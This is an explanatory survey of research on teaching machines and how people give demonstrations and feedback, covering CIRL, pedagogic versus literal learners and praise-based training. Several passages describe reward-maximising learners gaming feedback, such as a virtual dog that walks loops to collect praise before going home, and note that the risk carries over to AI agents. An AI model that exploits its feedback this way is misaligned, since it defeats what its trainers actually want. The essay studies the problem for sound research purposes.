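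If the learner matches the teacher perfectly in the features it can see, the gap between their true rewards is at most the teaching risk times the distance between their feature expectations. Haug and colleagues also prove that, under a technical assumption about the set of possible policies, whenever the risk is above zero, the truly best policy looks suboptimal to the learner, whatever reward function it infers.

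Their remedy is to teach features as well as behaviour. For a human learner this could mean pointing out something she had overlooked, and for a robot it could mean installing a sensor. The teacher picks the feature that lowers the teaching risk most, the learner trains again, and they repeat the process. The features have to come from a fixed list, because a teacher who could convey any feature would simply convey the reward function.

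On 20 × 20 grids, this method did better than teaching random features and almost as well as simulating the learner's training with every candidate feature, which takes far longer and requires knowing the learning algorithm. But the teaching risk is pessimistic, as learners often performed well even when it was fairly high.

The teacher still needs to know what the learner can't see. *A Computational Model of Teacher-Student Co-Adaptation* (2025) describes a teacher who learns this while teaching. Some students in the model can't distinguish hair colour and others can't see hats, and the teacher keeps updating an estimate of which features each group can observe.

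### Making the teacher easier to copy

Robotics researchers often create this mismatch on purpose. They train a teacher program in simulation, where it has exact information about its surroundings, and then train a student to copy it using only a camera. According to *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (2025), such a student can learn only the average of the teacher's actions across situations it can't tell apart.

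A student that copies a teacher it cannot match can end up doing worse than the nearest behaviour it is capable of. Suppose there is a prize behind one of two doors, and only the teacher can see which. The teacher always walks straight to the correct door, so the student learns to choose each door half of the time. If the student could find the prize by first looking through a window, it would need a demonstration of going to the window, but the teacher has no reason to go there because it can already see where the prize is.

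*Student-Informed Teacher Training* (Messikommer, Xing and colleagues, 2024) subtracts a penalty from the teacher's reward whenever the teacher acts differently from how the student would. In one test, the shortest route runs through a maze with lava, and the student can't tell lava from path. A teacher trained without the penalty takes this route, which the student can't follow, while a teacher trained with it takes a longer way around the maze, which the student copies easily. In a drone-flying task, the teacher learns to point the camera forward so that the student can see obstacles. *RAIL* (2026) goes further and lets the teacher use only information that the student can also recover.

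A learner can fail to copy its teacher for mundane reasons. In *Learning from an Imitable Teacher*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to insert letter-shaped pegs into slots, using a scripted teacher that almost always succeeded. The teacher paused before letting go of a peg. The student had no memory, so it couldn't tell how long it had already paused, and one version failed all 240 attempts, typically by holding the peg in place until time ran out. The researchers shortened the pauses, varied the teacher's habits and added examples of recovery from the student's own mistakes. The competition score for the task rose from 0.44 to 0.82 with 32% more data and the same network, and later to 0.88. More data can't be the whole explanation, because one intermediate version had 6% fewer training episodes than its predecessor but solved 61 of 80 test cases instead of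 34. But they made several changes at once, so it's hard to say which mattered most.

People can also learn to tailor their demonstrations. In *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback*, Takahashi, Sasaki and Matsubara (2026) had 15 people use a hand-held gripper to demonstrate two tasks for a real robot. Without feedback, people often moved faster than the robot could or strayed outside its workspace. With feedback, a screen showed them which parts of their motions the robot couldn't reproduce, or the handle vibrated when they made such a motion, or both. The robot inserted a peg in 90% of trials after demonstrations with both kinds of feedback, compared with 0% after demonstrations without any. For tracing circles, the figures were 88% and 26.7%.

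Everyone first gave demonstrations without feedback, so practice may explain some of the improvement. The new method also filtered out infeasible motions during training, but this made little difference with the full data, as the robot still succeeded in 88% of trials on both tasks without the filter. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from better demonstrations.

### Working around a limit or removing it

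The robot results make the general idea more credible, but they don't test the algorithms of Tschiatschek and colleagues or of Haug and colleagues. Both groups' experiments are small simulations with linear rewards, and another reviewer of Tschiatschek and colleagues pointed out how different their grid is from the driving, cooking and surgery in their introduction. A large neural network that can't match a demonstration may, like the student at the two doors, respond in some way other than projection.

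Except for feature teaching, these methods treat the learner's limits as fixed. That makes sense for a vegetarian or a robot arm's top speed, but the developer of an AI system can often change the learner, for example by adding a sensor or training away an unwanted preference. Demonstrations tailored to the old limit then hold the learner back. If the developer removes the refusal to take more than one star, a learner that keeps matching (1, 9) still earns 9.1, while one that keeps matching (10, 0) now earns 10.

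Whether to work around a preference also depends on whether the developer wants the learner to have it. A car's preference for safe roads is probably worth keeping, even if it uses somewhat more fuel. If the preference is a fault, tailored demonstrations improve the behaviour but leave the fault in place, and they can make it harder to notice. A learner that copies (1, 9) perfectly gives no sign that it would refuse a second star. The teacher in AdAware-Vol found this out only because she first demonstrated what she actually wanted.

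## Learners that assume they are being taught

The learners described so far don't consider why each example was chosen. Teaching such a learner a rectangle on a grid can take six labelled points. If the learner knows that a helpful teacher chose the points, two can be enough. It sees two points marked "inside", assumes the teacher put them in opposite corners because they are most useful there, and draws the rectangle between them. Assuming that it is being taught lets a learner infer more from the same examples, but can mislead it if the examples came from someone who wasn't teaching.

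### Learning from the choice of examples

Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, describe this kind of inference with two equations. The teacher has a hypothesis h in mind and picks data d according to how strongly d would lead the learner to believe h:

P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α.

The learner applies Bayes' rule, knowing that the teacher picks data this way:

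P_learner(h | d) ∝ P_teacher(d | h) × P(h).

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and P(h) is how probable the learner thought h was beforehand. The exponent α sets how selective the teacher is. At 0 she picks at random among true examples, and as α grows she gets closer to always picking the best one. Shafto and colleagues set α to 1 and argue that a less selective teacher is more robust, because which example is best depends on exactly what the learner believes.

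Each equation depends on the other. One way to solve them is to start with someone who isn't teaching, work out what a learner would infer from her behaviour, then how a teacher would use that, and so on until the answers stop changing.

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, give a simple case. A robot watches someone walk through a park and wants to know whether walking on the grass is allowed. Pavement is always allowed. A literal teacher acts on the objective itself, which here means that she just walks to where she is going. If grass is forbidden she takes the pavement, and if it is allowed she takes either route equally often. A literal learner assumes this kind of teacher. If it starts with even odds and sees her take the pavement, it concludes

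P(allowed | pavement) = (½ × ½) / (½ × ½ + ½ × 1) = 1/3.

A pedagogic teacher acts to reveal the objective, so she always walks on the grass if it is allowed. A pedagogic learner assumes its teacher acts this way, so when it sees someone take the pavement, it puts the probability that grass is allowed at 0.

The two equations reach the same answer gradually. Walking on the grass would raise the literal learner's belief in "allowed" to 1, while taking the pavement would leave it at 1/3. With α = 1, a teacher trying to convey "allowed" therefore chooses the grass three times as often as the pavement. A learner that expects this puts only 1/5 on "allowed" after seeing her on the pavement. Further rounds lower this to 1/7, 1/9 and so on, towards 0.

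People seem to teach and learn in roughly this way. Shafto and colleagues showed 18 students rectangles and had them pick two points to teach each one. Points inside the rectangle were mostly in the corners (87%, after adjusting for area), and 97% of the points outside were close to the edge. The researchers showed other students labelled points and said a teacher had chosen the points to be helpful. These students tended to draw rectangles with the points in the corners, although the researchers had actually generated the points from preset patterns.

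Even infants may make this kind of inference, and it can mislead them. Shafto and colleagues cite an experiment in which an adult repeatedly hides a toy under one container, then hides it under another while a ten-month-old watches. Infants often still look under the first container. They make this mistake less often if the adult does the earlier rounds without calling their name or making eye contact. Perhaps those cues make the hiding look like a lesson about where the toy belongs.

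### Showing a task and just doing it

*Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) tested whether people demonstrate a task differently when they mean to teach it. Sixty people moved through a grid to a goal worth 10 points. White tiles were always safe, while orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe (0 points) or dangerous (−2 points), giving eight possible reward functions. Both groups were told which colours were safe. One group played for points. The other group was also told that another person would watch their moves and then play on a different grid, and that they would receive that person's points as a bonus.

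People in the first group took efficient routes to the goal. Those teaching took detours to cross several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when they could have used white ones, and sometimes went back and forth. On average, they returned to a tile they had already visited 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 times in the first group. Each extra step onto an orange tile is further evidence that orange is safe, even though going in circles doesn't help reach the goal. Despite the extra steps, those teaching won about as many points as the first group.

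In another experiment, people went to a goal either to teach where it was or just to play. Reaching the goal was enough to reveal it, but those teaching still tended to approach from the side that ruled out other goals earlier. They did so an average of 1.82 times out of 3, compared with 1.05 for those just playing. For a third goal, those teaching also swerved more often, which the researchers' model of teaching had not predicted.

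Ho and colleagues then gave the demonstrations from the coloured grid to a standard IRL algorithm, which assumes that people are just doing the task. It estimated the rewards more accurately when the people had been trying to teach, so their tailoring helped even though the algorithm didn't account for it. This is a case of selecting, because the demonstrations lost no points and nobody had to show a worse way of reaching the goal.

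### Teaching as part of a shared task

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues explain in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) why we should expect people to demonstrate this way. They object that ordinary IRL assumes the person acts as if the robot weren't there. Someone who makes coffee efficiently, for example, never shows the robot where the spare supplies are.

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) treats the situation as a game played by a human and a robot. Both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows the reward parameters θ. The human teaches and the robot learns, though the rules require neither, because both lose reward if the robot doesn't know what the human wants.

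In one example, a woman and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ. She makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. At the start, the robot treats every θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she were alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one item of each kind, worth 1.00. But a robot that sees two staples, and assumes she acts as if alone, infers only that θ is below 0.5. Its average estimate is 0.25, so it makes 90 staples, which are worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, it infers that θ is exactly 0.5 and makes 50 of each, which are worth 50 to her. Making one of each therefore loses her 0.02 on her own items but gains her 4.1 on the robot's.

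Making two staples gives a total of 92 × (1 − θ), and making one of each gives 51. These are equal at θ = 41/92, and the same calculation for paperclips gives 51/92. She should therefore make one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55, while someone acting alone would do so only at exactly 0.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this example to prove that acting optimally by oneself is not, in general, the best way to teach in CIRL.

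The demonstration is a mild case of substituting because it gives the robot a slightly wrong belief about θ but leads it to a better choice. In this example, the robot would make exactly the same items if it knew she was teaching, so the whole gain comes from her choice of demonstration.

They also tested the idea in simulation. A robot watches a path across a map, infers the rewards with IRL and then has to collect as much reward as it can from a random starting place. The usual expert demonstration goes straight to the place with the highest reward and stays there, so the robot learns little about anywhere else. The instructive demonstration is the path τ that maximises

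φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖².

The first term is the reward along the path. The second penalizes the difference between the path's feature totals and φ_θ, the totals that the robot would expect from someone with the reward parameters θ. η sets the weight of this penalty. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' illustrated example, this path visits both places with high rewards. Across 500 randomly chosen reward functions, the robot did significantly better after instructive demonstrations, with both 3 and 10 features.

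The robot did best when it expected the demonstrator to be fairly good but not perfect. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a path, and one that expects perfection can't distinguish between reward functions that have the same best path.

The robot in these tests was literal, but a natural next step was to let it take the teaching into account. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) recommends that robots interpret people's actions much as a listener works out what a speaker means. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a much faster way to solve CIRL games. In its solutions, the human teaches, the robot interprets her behaviour as teaching, and she receives more reward as a result. But these solutions assume that both players follow the plan, and Hadfield-Menell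 and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program the human.

### Which wrong assumption is worse

A robot's designer may not know whether its users will teach or just act. Milli and Dragan ask which assumption is safer. They write H₀ for the literal human and R₀ for the literal robot, which does as well as possible with H₀. The pedagogic human H₁ does at least as well with R₀ as H₀ does, and the pedagogic robot R₁ does as well as possible with H₁. If U is the payoff that the two share, then in any such game

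U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁).

The proof takes one line for each inequality:

1. R₁ is the best response to H₁, so R₀ can't do better with H₁.
2. H₁ is at least as good as H₀ for R₀.
3. R₀ is the best response to H₀, so R₁ can't do better with H₀.

The grass example shows how large the differences can be. The table gives the average squared error in the learner's probability that grass is allowed, where the truth is 1 if grass is allowed and 0 if not, and the two cases are equally likely.

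| Teacher | Learner | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | Pedagogic | 0 |
| Pedagogic | Literal | 0.06 |
| Literal | Literal | 0.17 |
| Literal | Pedagogic | 0.25 |

The last pairing is the worst. A literal walker sometimes takes the pavement even when grass is allowed, and the pedagogic learner then becomes certain of something false, which the literal learner never does.

When both the person and the learner start out literal, the error is 0.17. It falls to 0.06 if only the person switches to teaching, and rises to 0.25 if only the learner switches to assuming that it is being taught. Tailored feedback can therefore help an ordinary learner, provided that the teacher correctly predicts how the learner will interpret it. A learner that assumes its feedback is tailored depends on people tailoring it in the way it assumes. Reward models in RLHF are normally literal, because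 their training treats each comparison as a statement about which output is better.

Which robot to build still depends on how people actually behave, which the proof can't show. The ranking shows that one mismatch is worse than the other, but the pedagogic robot does better when people do teach. In the grass example, it has the lower average error if more than 60% of people are pedagogic.

### Real people who try to teach

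Milli and Dragan therefore tested both robots on the demonstrations that Ho and colleagues had collected from 60 people on the coloured grid, with eight possible reward functions. They measured how often the reward function that each robot rated most probable was the correct one. The pedagogic robot had an advantage because its model of teachers used the settings that earlier research had found to fit these same demonstrations best.

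The pedagogic robot did better with simulated teachers who followed the model, as the theory predicts. The literal robot was slightly more accurate with real people who were trying to teach, though the difference was not statistically significant. It did better with people who were only playing for points.

One reason may be that many people who wanted to teach didn't do it as the pedagogic model predicts. Milli and Dragan compared how well the two models fitted each person. The literal model fitted better for 89.7% of those who were only playing, but the pedagogic model fitted better for only 70.0% of those who were trying to teach. When they simulated a population with this mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed.

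This can't be the whole explanation, because in the simulation the pedagogic robot still did better at 90%. Real people must also have differed from the model in other ways, and the literal robot handled those differences better. The swerving that Ho and colleagues observed also suggests that people have teaching habits of their own.

Milli and Dragan tested a possible remedy, a more realistic model in which people choose some actions to teach and others just to do the task. It predicted the behaviour of people who were trying to teach far better than models that assume people only teach or only do the task, but the robot's guesses about the rewards were no more accurate.

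### Predicting people better and understanding them worse

A better model of behaviour can even make a robot's guesses worse. Milli and Dragan prove this with a small abstract example, restated here with drinks. Suppose a robot has to work out whether each person in a kitchen wants tea or coffee. Of three people who want tea, two open the tea tin and one fills the kettle. Of six who want coffee, two fill the kettle and four grind beans.

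Two models are the same for tea drinkers but differ for coffee drinkers. In model A, a third of coffee drinkers fill the kettle, which is correct. In model B, two thirds do. Model A predicts behaviour better, and assigns the observed actions four times the probability that model B does.

Now the robot sees someone fill the kettle. It starts with even odds between tea and coffee. With model A it stays at 1/2 for each, since a third of both groups fill the kettle. With model B it moves to 2/3 for coffee, and two of the three people at the kettle do want coffee. Multiplying the probabilities that the robot gives to the right drink for all nine people yields 1/8, or 0.125, with model A and 1/3 × (2/3)², or 0.148, with model B. (The paper has a cube in place of the square, but its own data give a square, and its claim holds only with the square.)

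The example depends on a second mistake. The robot starts with even odds, although twice as many people want coffee as tea, and the error in model B happens to compensate. If the robot started with the right odds, model A would also give 2/3 for coffee. A learner with a correct model and correct starting odds can't do better on average with a worse model. But real models of people always have some errors, and correcting one can make the learner's inferences worse if it was offsetting another. So a pedagogic learner whose model fits people's behaviour well can still infer their goals incorrectly.

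### Where presuming a teacher has worked

Later work has found situations in which learners do benefit from taking their teacher into account. In 2021, Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, in *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning*, designed a learner of this kind for models that learn by gradient descent, in small adjustments that reduce their error. In each round, the teacher sees a batch of examples, typically 20, and picks the one that should help the learner most. An ordinary learner adjusts its parameters ν to fit this example. The teacher-aware learner also considers the examples the teacher passed over:

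ν_new = ν − ηg(chosen) − 2βη²[g(chosen) − average g].

Here g is the gradient, the direction in which an example would change the parameters, and η is the step size. The average covers the whole batch and gives more weight to examples that the learner estimates a teacher would be likely to choose. The extra term moves the parameters further in the direction that distinguishes the chosen example from the others. The number β sets how strongly the update relies on the assumption that the teacher chose well, and β = 0 gives ordinary gradient descent.

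With simulated teachers, this learner learned much faster in regression, image classification and IRL. It did almost as well when it compared the chosen example with only one of the others. It could even learn from a teacher who always picked the least helpful example, as long as β was set to a negative value to account for this.

Yuan and colleagues also tested the teacher-aware learner with human teachers. Participants saw a map of good, bad and neutral tiles, along with the learner's current beliefs about them, and picked the most helpful of ten arrows, each showing which way to go from one tile. On all five maps, the teacher-aware learner ended up closer to the true rewards than the ordinary learner, although it gained less than with a simulated teacher. The benefit disappeared when a teacher picked arrows at random, because the learner treated the random choices as deliberate.

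This seems to conflict with Milli and Dragan's results, but the tasks were quite different. Everyone who taught Yuan and colleagues' learner had to pick the most helpful of ten options, so nobody could simply do the task instead of teaching. The learner also knew which options each person had rejected. On the coloured grid, people could take any route, and the robot had to guess what they might have done instead. Assuming that people are teaching is probably safer when the designer also controls how they teach.

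Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, answer Milli and Dragan more directly, arguing that a literal robot can leave people with no way to get what they want. In their example, a person and a robot build a shape from blocks, starting with one block on top of another. Shape A needs two more blocks at the side. Shape B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The person places the next block and the robot places the last.

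Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 0.2 that she wants A, and she places her block at the side. Someone who wants A always does this, while a literal person who wants B does it half the time. The probability of A rises to 2 × 0.2/1.2, or 1/3, so the robot still expects B and puts its block on top. Putting hers on top would have made A impossible. Whenever the robot's initial probability for A is below 1/3, no move of hers will lead to shape A.

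A pedagogic robot reasons that someone who wanted B would have put her block on top, because this leaves no doubt. It therefore takes a block at the side to mean A, however improbable A seemed at first. The person loses nothing by giving the signal, because the order doesn't matter for B. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning gives the best possible result in all games where people can signal unambiguously without losing anything. They argue that the robot gives people more control even if it is wrong about how they behave, because it responds more to what they do.

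That is an advantage for people who know how the robot will interpret them, but others may be worse off. If 20% of people want A, the rest want B, and everyone acts literally, the literal robot builds the wrong shape for the 20% who want A. The pedagogic robot builds the wrong shape for half of those who want B, or 40% of all people. If everyone teaches, the pedagogic robot makes no mistakes and the literal one still fails 20% of the time. The pedagogic robot is therefore better only if more than half of the people teach. People might learn to teach after seeing the robot build the wrong shape, but the paper's tests are simulations without human participants.

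### Recognising teaching and making it easier

A learner could also try to tell from the examples whether someone is teaching. *Pedagogical learning* (2017) studied how people teach regular expressions (patterns for matching text) by giving examples that do or don't match. The helpful examples came in clusters, so their order carried information that a learner would miss if it treated them as a random sample. The paper includes a proof of concept for adding this kind of reasoning to an existing learning algorithm.

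Language models don't yet seem to recognise teaching reliably. *Beyond Skepticism* (2026) tested them on excerpts from real language tutorials, teachers' feedback videos and translation forums. Their judgements about the teaching often barely correlated with those of a rational model. A specially designed prompt raised the correlations to between 0.29 and 0.35, which is still weak.

Milli and Dragan suggest making robots easier to teach instead of having them assume more about their teachers. Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026), in *What Do You Think I Think?*, designed a learner that does this by tracking what its teacher thinks it knows. People taught it a rule for sorting cards into two bins, such as separating red cards from blue ones. A teacher may keep sorting cards by color but forget to include ones that would rule out sorting by shape. When the learner infers that its teacher has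 probably left such a gap, it tells her which rule it infers she is teaching and which alternative it hasn't ruled out.

Callaghan and colleagues compared this learner with two simpler ones in a study with 30 people. The simpler learners also sometimes gave two pieces of feedback at once, but didn't model the teacher's beliefs. People chose significantly more informative cards for the learner that modeled their beliefs, and they tended to find its feedback more useful. A wrong guess about the teacher is also less harmful when the learner uses it to decide what to tell her, because she can ignore an unnecessary remark.

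## How people actually give feedback to learning machines

Someone demonstrating a route to teach it may walk differently from someone who just wants to get there. People also seem to use rewards and punishments to communicate. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015), Ho, Littman and colleagues described two ways a teacher might expect a learner to interpret feedback. Parents who give their daughter a sticker for using the toilet may expect her to think that this is a good way to get stickers, or to realise that they are telling her she did the right thing.

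These expectations fit two kinds of learner. A reward maximiser treats feedback as something to collect. It values an action a in state s at

Q(s,a) = f + γ × (the highest Q available in the next state),

where f is the feedback it gets now and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much it cares about later feedback. A signal reader instead treats feedback as evidence about π*, the policy its teacher has in mind. After feedback f₁, f₂ and so on, it applies Bayes' rule:

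P(π* | feedback) ∝ P(π*) × P(f₁ | π*) × P(f₂ | π*) × …

In the simplest version, it expects praise for actions that π* would choose and punishment for all others.

Praise has the same effect on both learners if the task is a single choice, such as pressing a lever once, but the two can behave very differently when the task takes several steps.

### How praise can send a dog in circles

Ho and colleagues tested this with a virtual dog in a three-by-three yard of tiles. A path runs up the left side and along the top to the house in the top right corner, and the other four tiles are garden. The dog starts at the bottom left and should go up twice, then right twice.

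Suppose the owner praises every correct step, including a step from the garden back onto the path, and scolds the dog for every step into or through the garden. Praise is worth 0.5 to the dog, a scolding is worth −0.5, and the treats for entering the house are worth 1. The dog could go straight home, or first walk a lap that brings it back to the start: up, up, right, down, down, left.

| Route | Steps | Feedback | Total |
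|---|---|---|---|
| Straight home | 4 | 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 1 | 2.5 |
| One lap through the garden | 6 | 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 | 1.0 |
| One lap, then home | 10 | 1.0 + 2.5 | 3.5 |

A reward maximiser with ten steps a day will therefore do a lap before it goes home. With no step limit, it would circle forever if it gave later feedback enough weight. A signal reader goes straight home, because its owner has praised every step of that route.

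The owner can make the lap unattractive by praising less. If each correct step earned 0.1 instead of 0.5, the lap would come to −0.6. This is a case of rescaling, since correct steps still earn praise and the house still earns the most. (Designers can also add rewards for intermediate steps in a form that never makes a loop worthwhile.)

### People keep praising anyway

*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) combined the original data with several new experiments. In the first experiment, 39 people saw 24 different dogs make one move each. They responded to each move on a slider that ran from a mild electric shock (−1) to a few treats (+1). Their feedback for the six moves of the lap added up to 1.20 on average, so a learner that maximised reward would have gained by completing it.

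People didn't seem to be relying on the scoldings to deter the dog. When asked what a dog would prefer, 35 of the 39 people chose two scoldings followed by four praises over no feedback, the same mixture that the lap earns in the example. Sixteen people also praised a dog whenever it stayed on the path, even if it was walking away from the house. A reward maximiser could exploit this by walking back and forth.

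People gave feedback that would reward some loop about as often with treats and shocks as with words, even though treats and shocks might seem more like incentives. Ho and colleagues gave 40 people a scale with only physical feedback and another 40 a scale with only verbal feedback, and 36 and 35 of them, respectively, gave feedback of this kind.

People do praise less as a dog improves. In another experiment, 37 people trained a single dog that followed a script, getting better over several days and then performing perfectly for two. On the last day, they gave the lap an average of 0.67. After seven perfect days, a different group of 41 people gave the lap only 0.19, which was not clearly different from zero, but they still gave about 0.4 for each correct step along the path.

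The strongest evidence comes from three experiments, with 180 people each, in which the learner actually learned from the feedback. Some people taught signal readers and others taught reward maximisers, without knowing which they had. Both kinds of learner generally learned to stay on the path, but only the signal readers reliably learned to go into the house. People whose dog was circling for praise cut their praise no more than people whose dog was doing well. The results were similar when the learner was a virtual four-year-old boy who had to reach the bathroom without walking on a white carpet.

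Better reward maximisers were, if anything, harder to teach. Those that planned ahead with a map of the yard usually did worse than those that learned by trial and error, because the planners were better at finding the loops.

Simulations showed that a reward maximiser could learn the task. A simulated teacher that punished steps into the garden or backwards along the path, and gave a reward only for reaching the house, taught all six versions of the learner, including the signal readers. This way of giving feedback would have worked whichever learner a person had, but people didn't use it.

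Ho and colleagues designed the yard to separate the two kinds of learner, so it can't show how often such loops arise elsewhere. They also didn't tell participants that the learner was an AI system, and participants had only ten short training days to notice what was going wrong. A language model whose complete answer is rated with a single number has no series of praised steps to repeat, so the danger is more relevant to AI agents that get feedback on each step of a long task.

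### Learners that read praise as a message

If people won't adapt their praise to a reward maximiser, developers can build a learner that suits the praise people give. In *Social is special*, Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) argue that feedback works best when the learner takes it as information about how good an action is. Their example is a writer whose mentor praises short, clear sentences. If he takes the praise to mean that such sentences are good, he will keep writing them after the mentor stops reading his work, but if he wanted only the praise, he would have no reason to.

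Algorithms based on this idea already existed. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014), in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, noticed that trainers differ in when they say nothing. They counted 125 cases in which people mostly rewarded correct actions and ignored wrong ones, and 93 in which people usually responded to both. In only 6 cases did people mostly punish wrong actions and ignore correct ones, and in 3 they rarely responded to either. (These add up to more than the 169 people in the two studies, so they may be counts of training sessions.)

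Silence from a trainer who mostly gives rewards is a bad sign, while silence from one who mostly punishes is a good one. The learner that Loftin and colleagues designed takes this into account. Let ε be the probability that the trainer misjudges an action, μ₊ the probability that she stays silent after an action she thinks is right, and μ₋ the same for one she thinks is wrong. Then

P(silence | right action) = (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋
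P(silence | wrong action) = εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋.

Suppose ε is 0.1, μ₊ is 0.1 and μ₋ is 0.9. Silence then follows 18% of right actions and 82% of wrong ones. If the learner starts out thinking an action is equally likely to be right or wrong, silence lowers its estimate that the action was right from 50% to 18%. If μ₊ and μ₋ were both 0.1, silence would not change the estimate.

To test this, they had people train an animated dog to chase rats away from a cornfield. Rats appeared at twelve points around the edge, and the dog had to learn which of four directions to run for each point. The new learner reached a fully correct policy in 53% of sessions. Two other learners treated feedback as numbers to average. The one that ignored silence reached a fully correct policy in 17% of sessions, and the one that counted silence as zero did so in 19%.

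A more advanced version infers the trainer's habits during training. Once it has learned from explicit feedback which way to run for one rat, it can check how often the trainer rewarded that action and how often she gave no feedback. In a second study, this version reached a fully correct policy in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for the simpler one. The simpler version had reached 53% in the first study, which recruited both university students and amateur dog trainers, while the second recruited only dog trainers. The difference in trainers may therefore have mattered as much as the algorithm. Many people in both studies never finished training even one dog.

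Neither version explains why praise fades as a learner improves. COACH, an algorithm that MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues introduced in 2017, treats feedback as an estimate of an action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than the learner's average behaviour in that situation. Suppose the right action is worth 10 and the wrong one 0. A learner that picks the right action 20% of the time averages 2, so the right action has an advantage of 8. Once the learner picks it 90% of the time, the average rises to 9 and the advantage falls to 1.

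An advantage also reverses the problem with the lap, because a learner that already follows the right path gains nothing from more praise. But people's feedback fits this idea only roughly. The correct step has no advantage for a dog that always takes it, yet people who had watched seven perfect days still gave about 0.4 for each correct step.

### What teachers think the learner is thinking

People who don't adapt to a learner's algorithm may still adapt to what they think the learner understands. In *Exploring Teaching with Evaluative Feedback*, Sarin and Cushman (2023) asked 243 people to help a partner find one valuable object among 64. The objects differed in six features, such as shape, colour and pattern. Participants could respond to each of the partner's choices only by rating it on a scale from "very bad" (−2) to "very good" (+2).

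The partner was really a program that made the same first three choices for everyone. It chose an object with nothing right, then one with the right shape, then one with the right shape and colour. Its fourth choice always had two features right, but which two depended on the group:

| What the fourth choice got right | Average feedback |
|---|---|
| Shape, right twice before, and a new feature | −0.27 |
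| Colour, right once before, and a new feature | −0.93 |
| Two new features | −1.32 |

The three groups gave different feedback, so teachers were not scoring only the object. Teachers were most negative about the two new features, which the learner had not got right before. If they had wanted to convey as much new information as possible, they should have been most positive about these. Sarin and Cushman suggest that teachers want to establish what the learner has understood before they build on it. Teachers may also have thought that a learner that dropped the right shape and colour had forgotten what it had been taught.

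Either way, the feedback was partly about the learner's progress. A learner that took −1.32 as a score for the object might wrongly conclude that its two new features were bad. So people do tailor their feedback to a learner, but they may be assuming that it learns the way a person would.

Studies of how people perceive learning robots support this. In *Can You See How I Learn?*, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) interviewed nine people and then showed videos of two simulated robots to another 34. One robot learned to clean up dirt without breaking vases, and the other learned to push a box of medication across a table. Observers described the robots in terms of goals, knowledge, decisions and ways of learning, much as they might describe a person. One interviewee, for instance, thought the learner wanted to reach the exit as safely as possible, although its rewards didn't include safety.

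All 34 people had read a short introduction to reinforcement learning. Yet the 1,105 statements that the researchers drew from their answers included only eight explicit mentions of machine learning or reinforcement learning as the way the robot learned.

They were much better at judging how far the robots had got. Their estimates of progress rose as the robots learned, and they noticed which robot was ahead at each stage. Ratings by the people who watched the scripted dog also closely matched its true ability, with an average correlation of 0.95. People can therefore be good at judging what a learner has learned without understanding how it learns. This may be enough to pick the next lesson, but not to work out what a particular reward will do.

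*Teaching is a Process* (Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens, 2026) reports how the same 34 people would have helped the robots. They answered an open question after each of six videos, giving 204 responses. Many of their suggestions could not be given through a rating button. Besides praising and criticising, people wanted to correct specific movements, demonstrate the task, or give the robot information such as a map of the room. Some would have left the robot alone so that it could practise.

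They also judged behaviour by different standards. Some compared it with what the robot had done before, and others with what the task required. If a push still misses the target but comes closer than the last one, a teacher using the first standard might praise it, while a teacher using the second might criticise it. A learner that receives only a number can't infer which standard the teacher used.

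Hilpert and colleagues deliberately gave people no chance to intervene. They argue that in live teaching, people distort their natural feedback to make up for the robot's faults, so such a study can't show how people would prefer to teach. But the people teaching the circling dogs hardly adjusted their praise, even though it wasn't working. How much people adapt probably depends on whether they can see what the problem is. The 204 responses are also only statements about teaching, and nobody tested whether the suggested help would have worked.

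### Partial credit

Teachers who agree on the right answer can still disagree about how wrong the other answers are. *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies* (Georgiou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied this with the card game Set. Each card has a number, shape, colour and fill. Three cards form a set if each of these properties is the same on all three cards or different on all three. A robot tried to find the only set on a board of twelve cards, and 36 people scored each attempt from 1 to 10.

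Correct answers earned an average of 9.87, so people hardly disagreed about those. For wrong answers, they gave credit for two things: how many of the three cards belonged to the correct set, and how many of the four properties followed the rules. Suppose the robot picks two of the right cards, but the third breaks the rules for every property. Someone who counts cards will score this higher than a pick with no right cards in which three properties follow the rules, while someone who checks the rules will score it lower. In a statistical model of each person's scores, nine people gave credit only for cards, seven only for properties, and 20 for both.

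Georgiou and colleagues then used each person's model to score 10 million simulated attempts on smaller boards of eight cards, and trained a separate neural network on each set of scores. On new boards, the networks found the correct set 62.9% of the time on average, ranging from 3.2% for the worst to 100% for the best. Guessing would succeed 1.8% of the time, since eight cards allow 56 different picks, so the worst network had learned almost nothing from scores that were consistent and seemed sensible.

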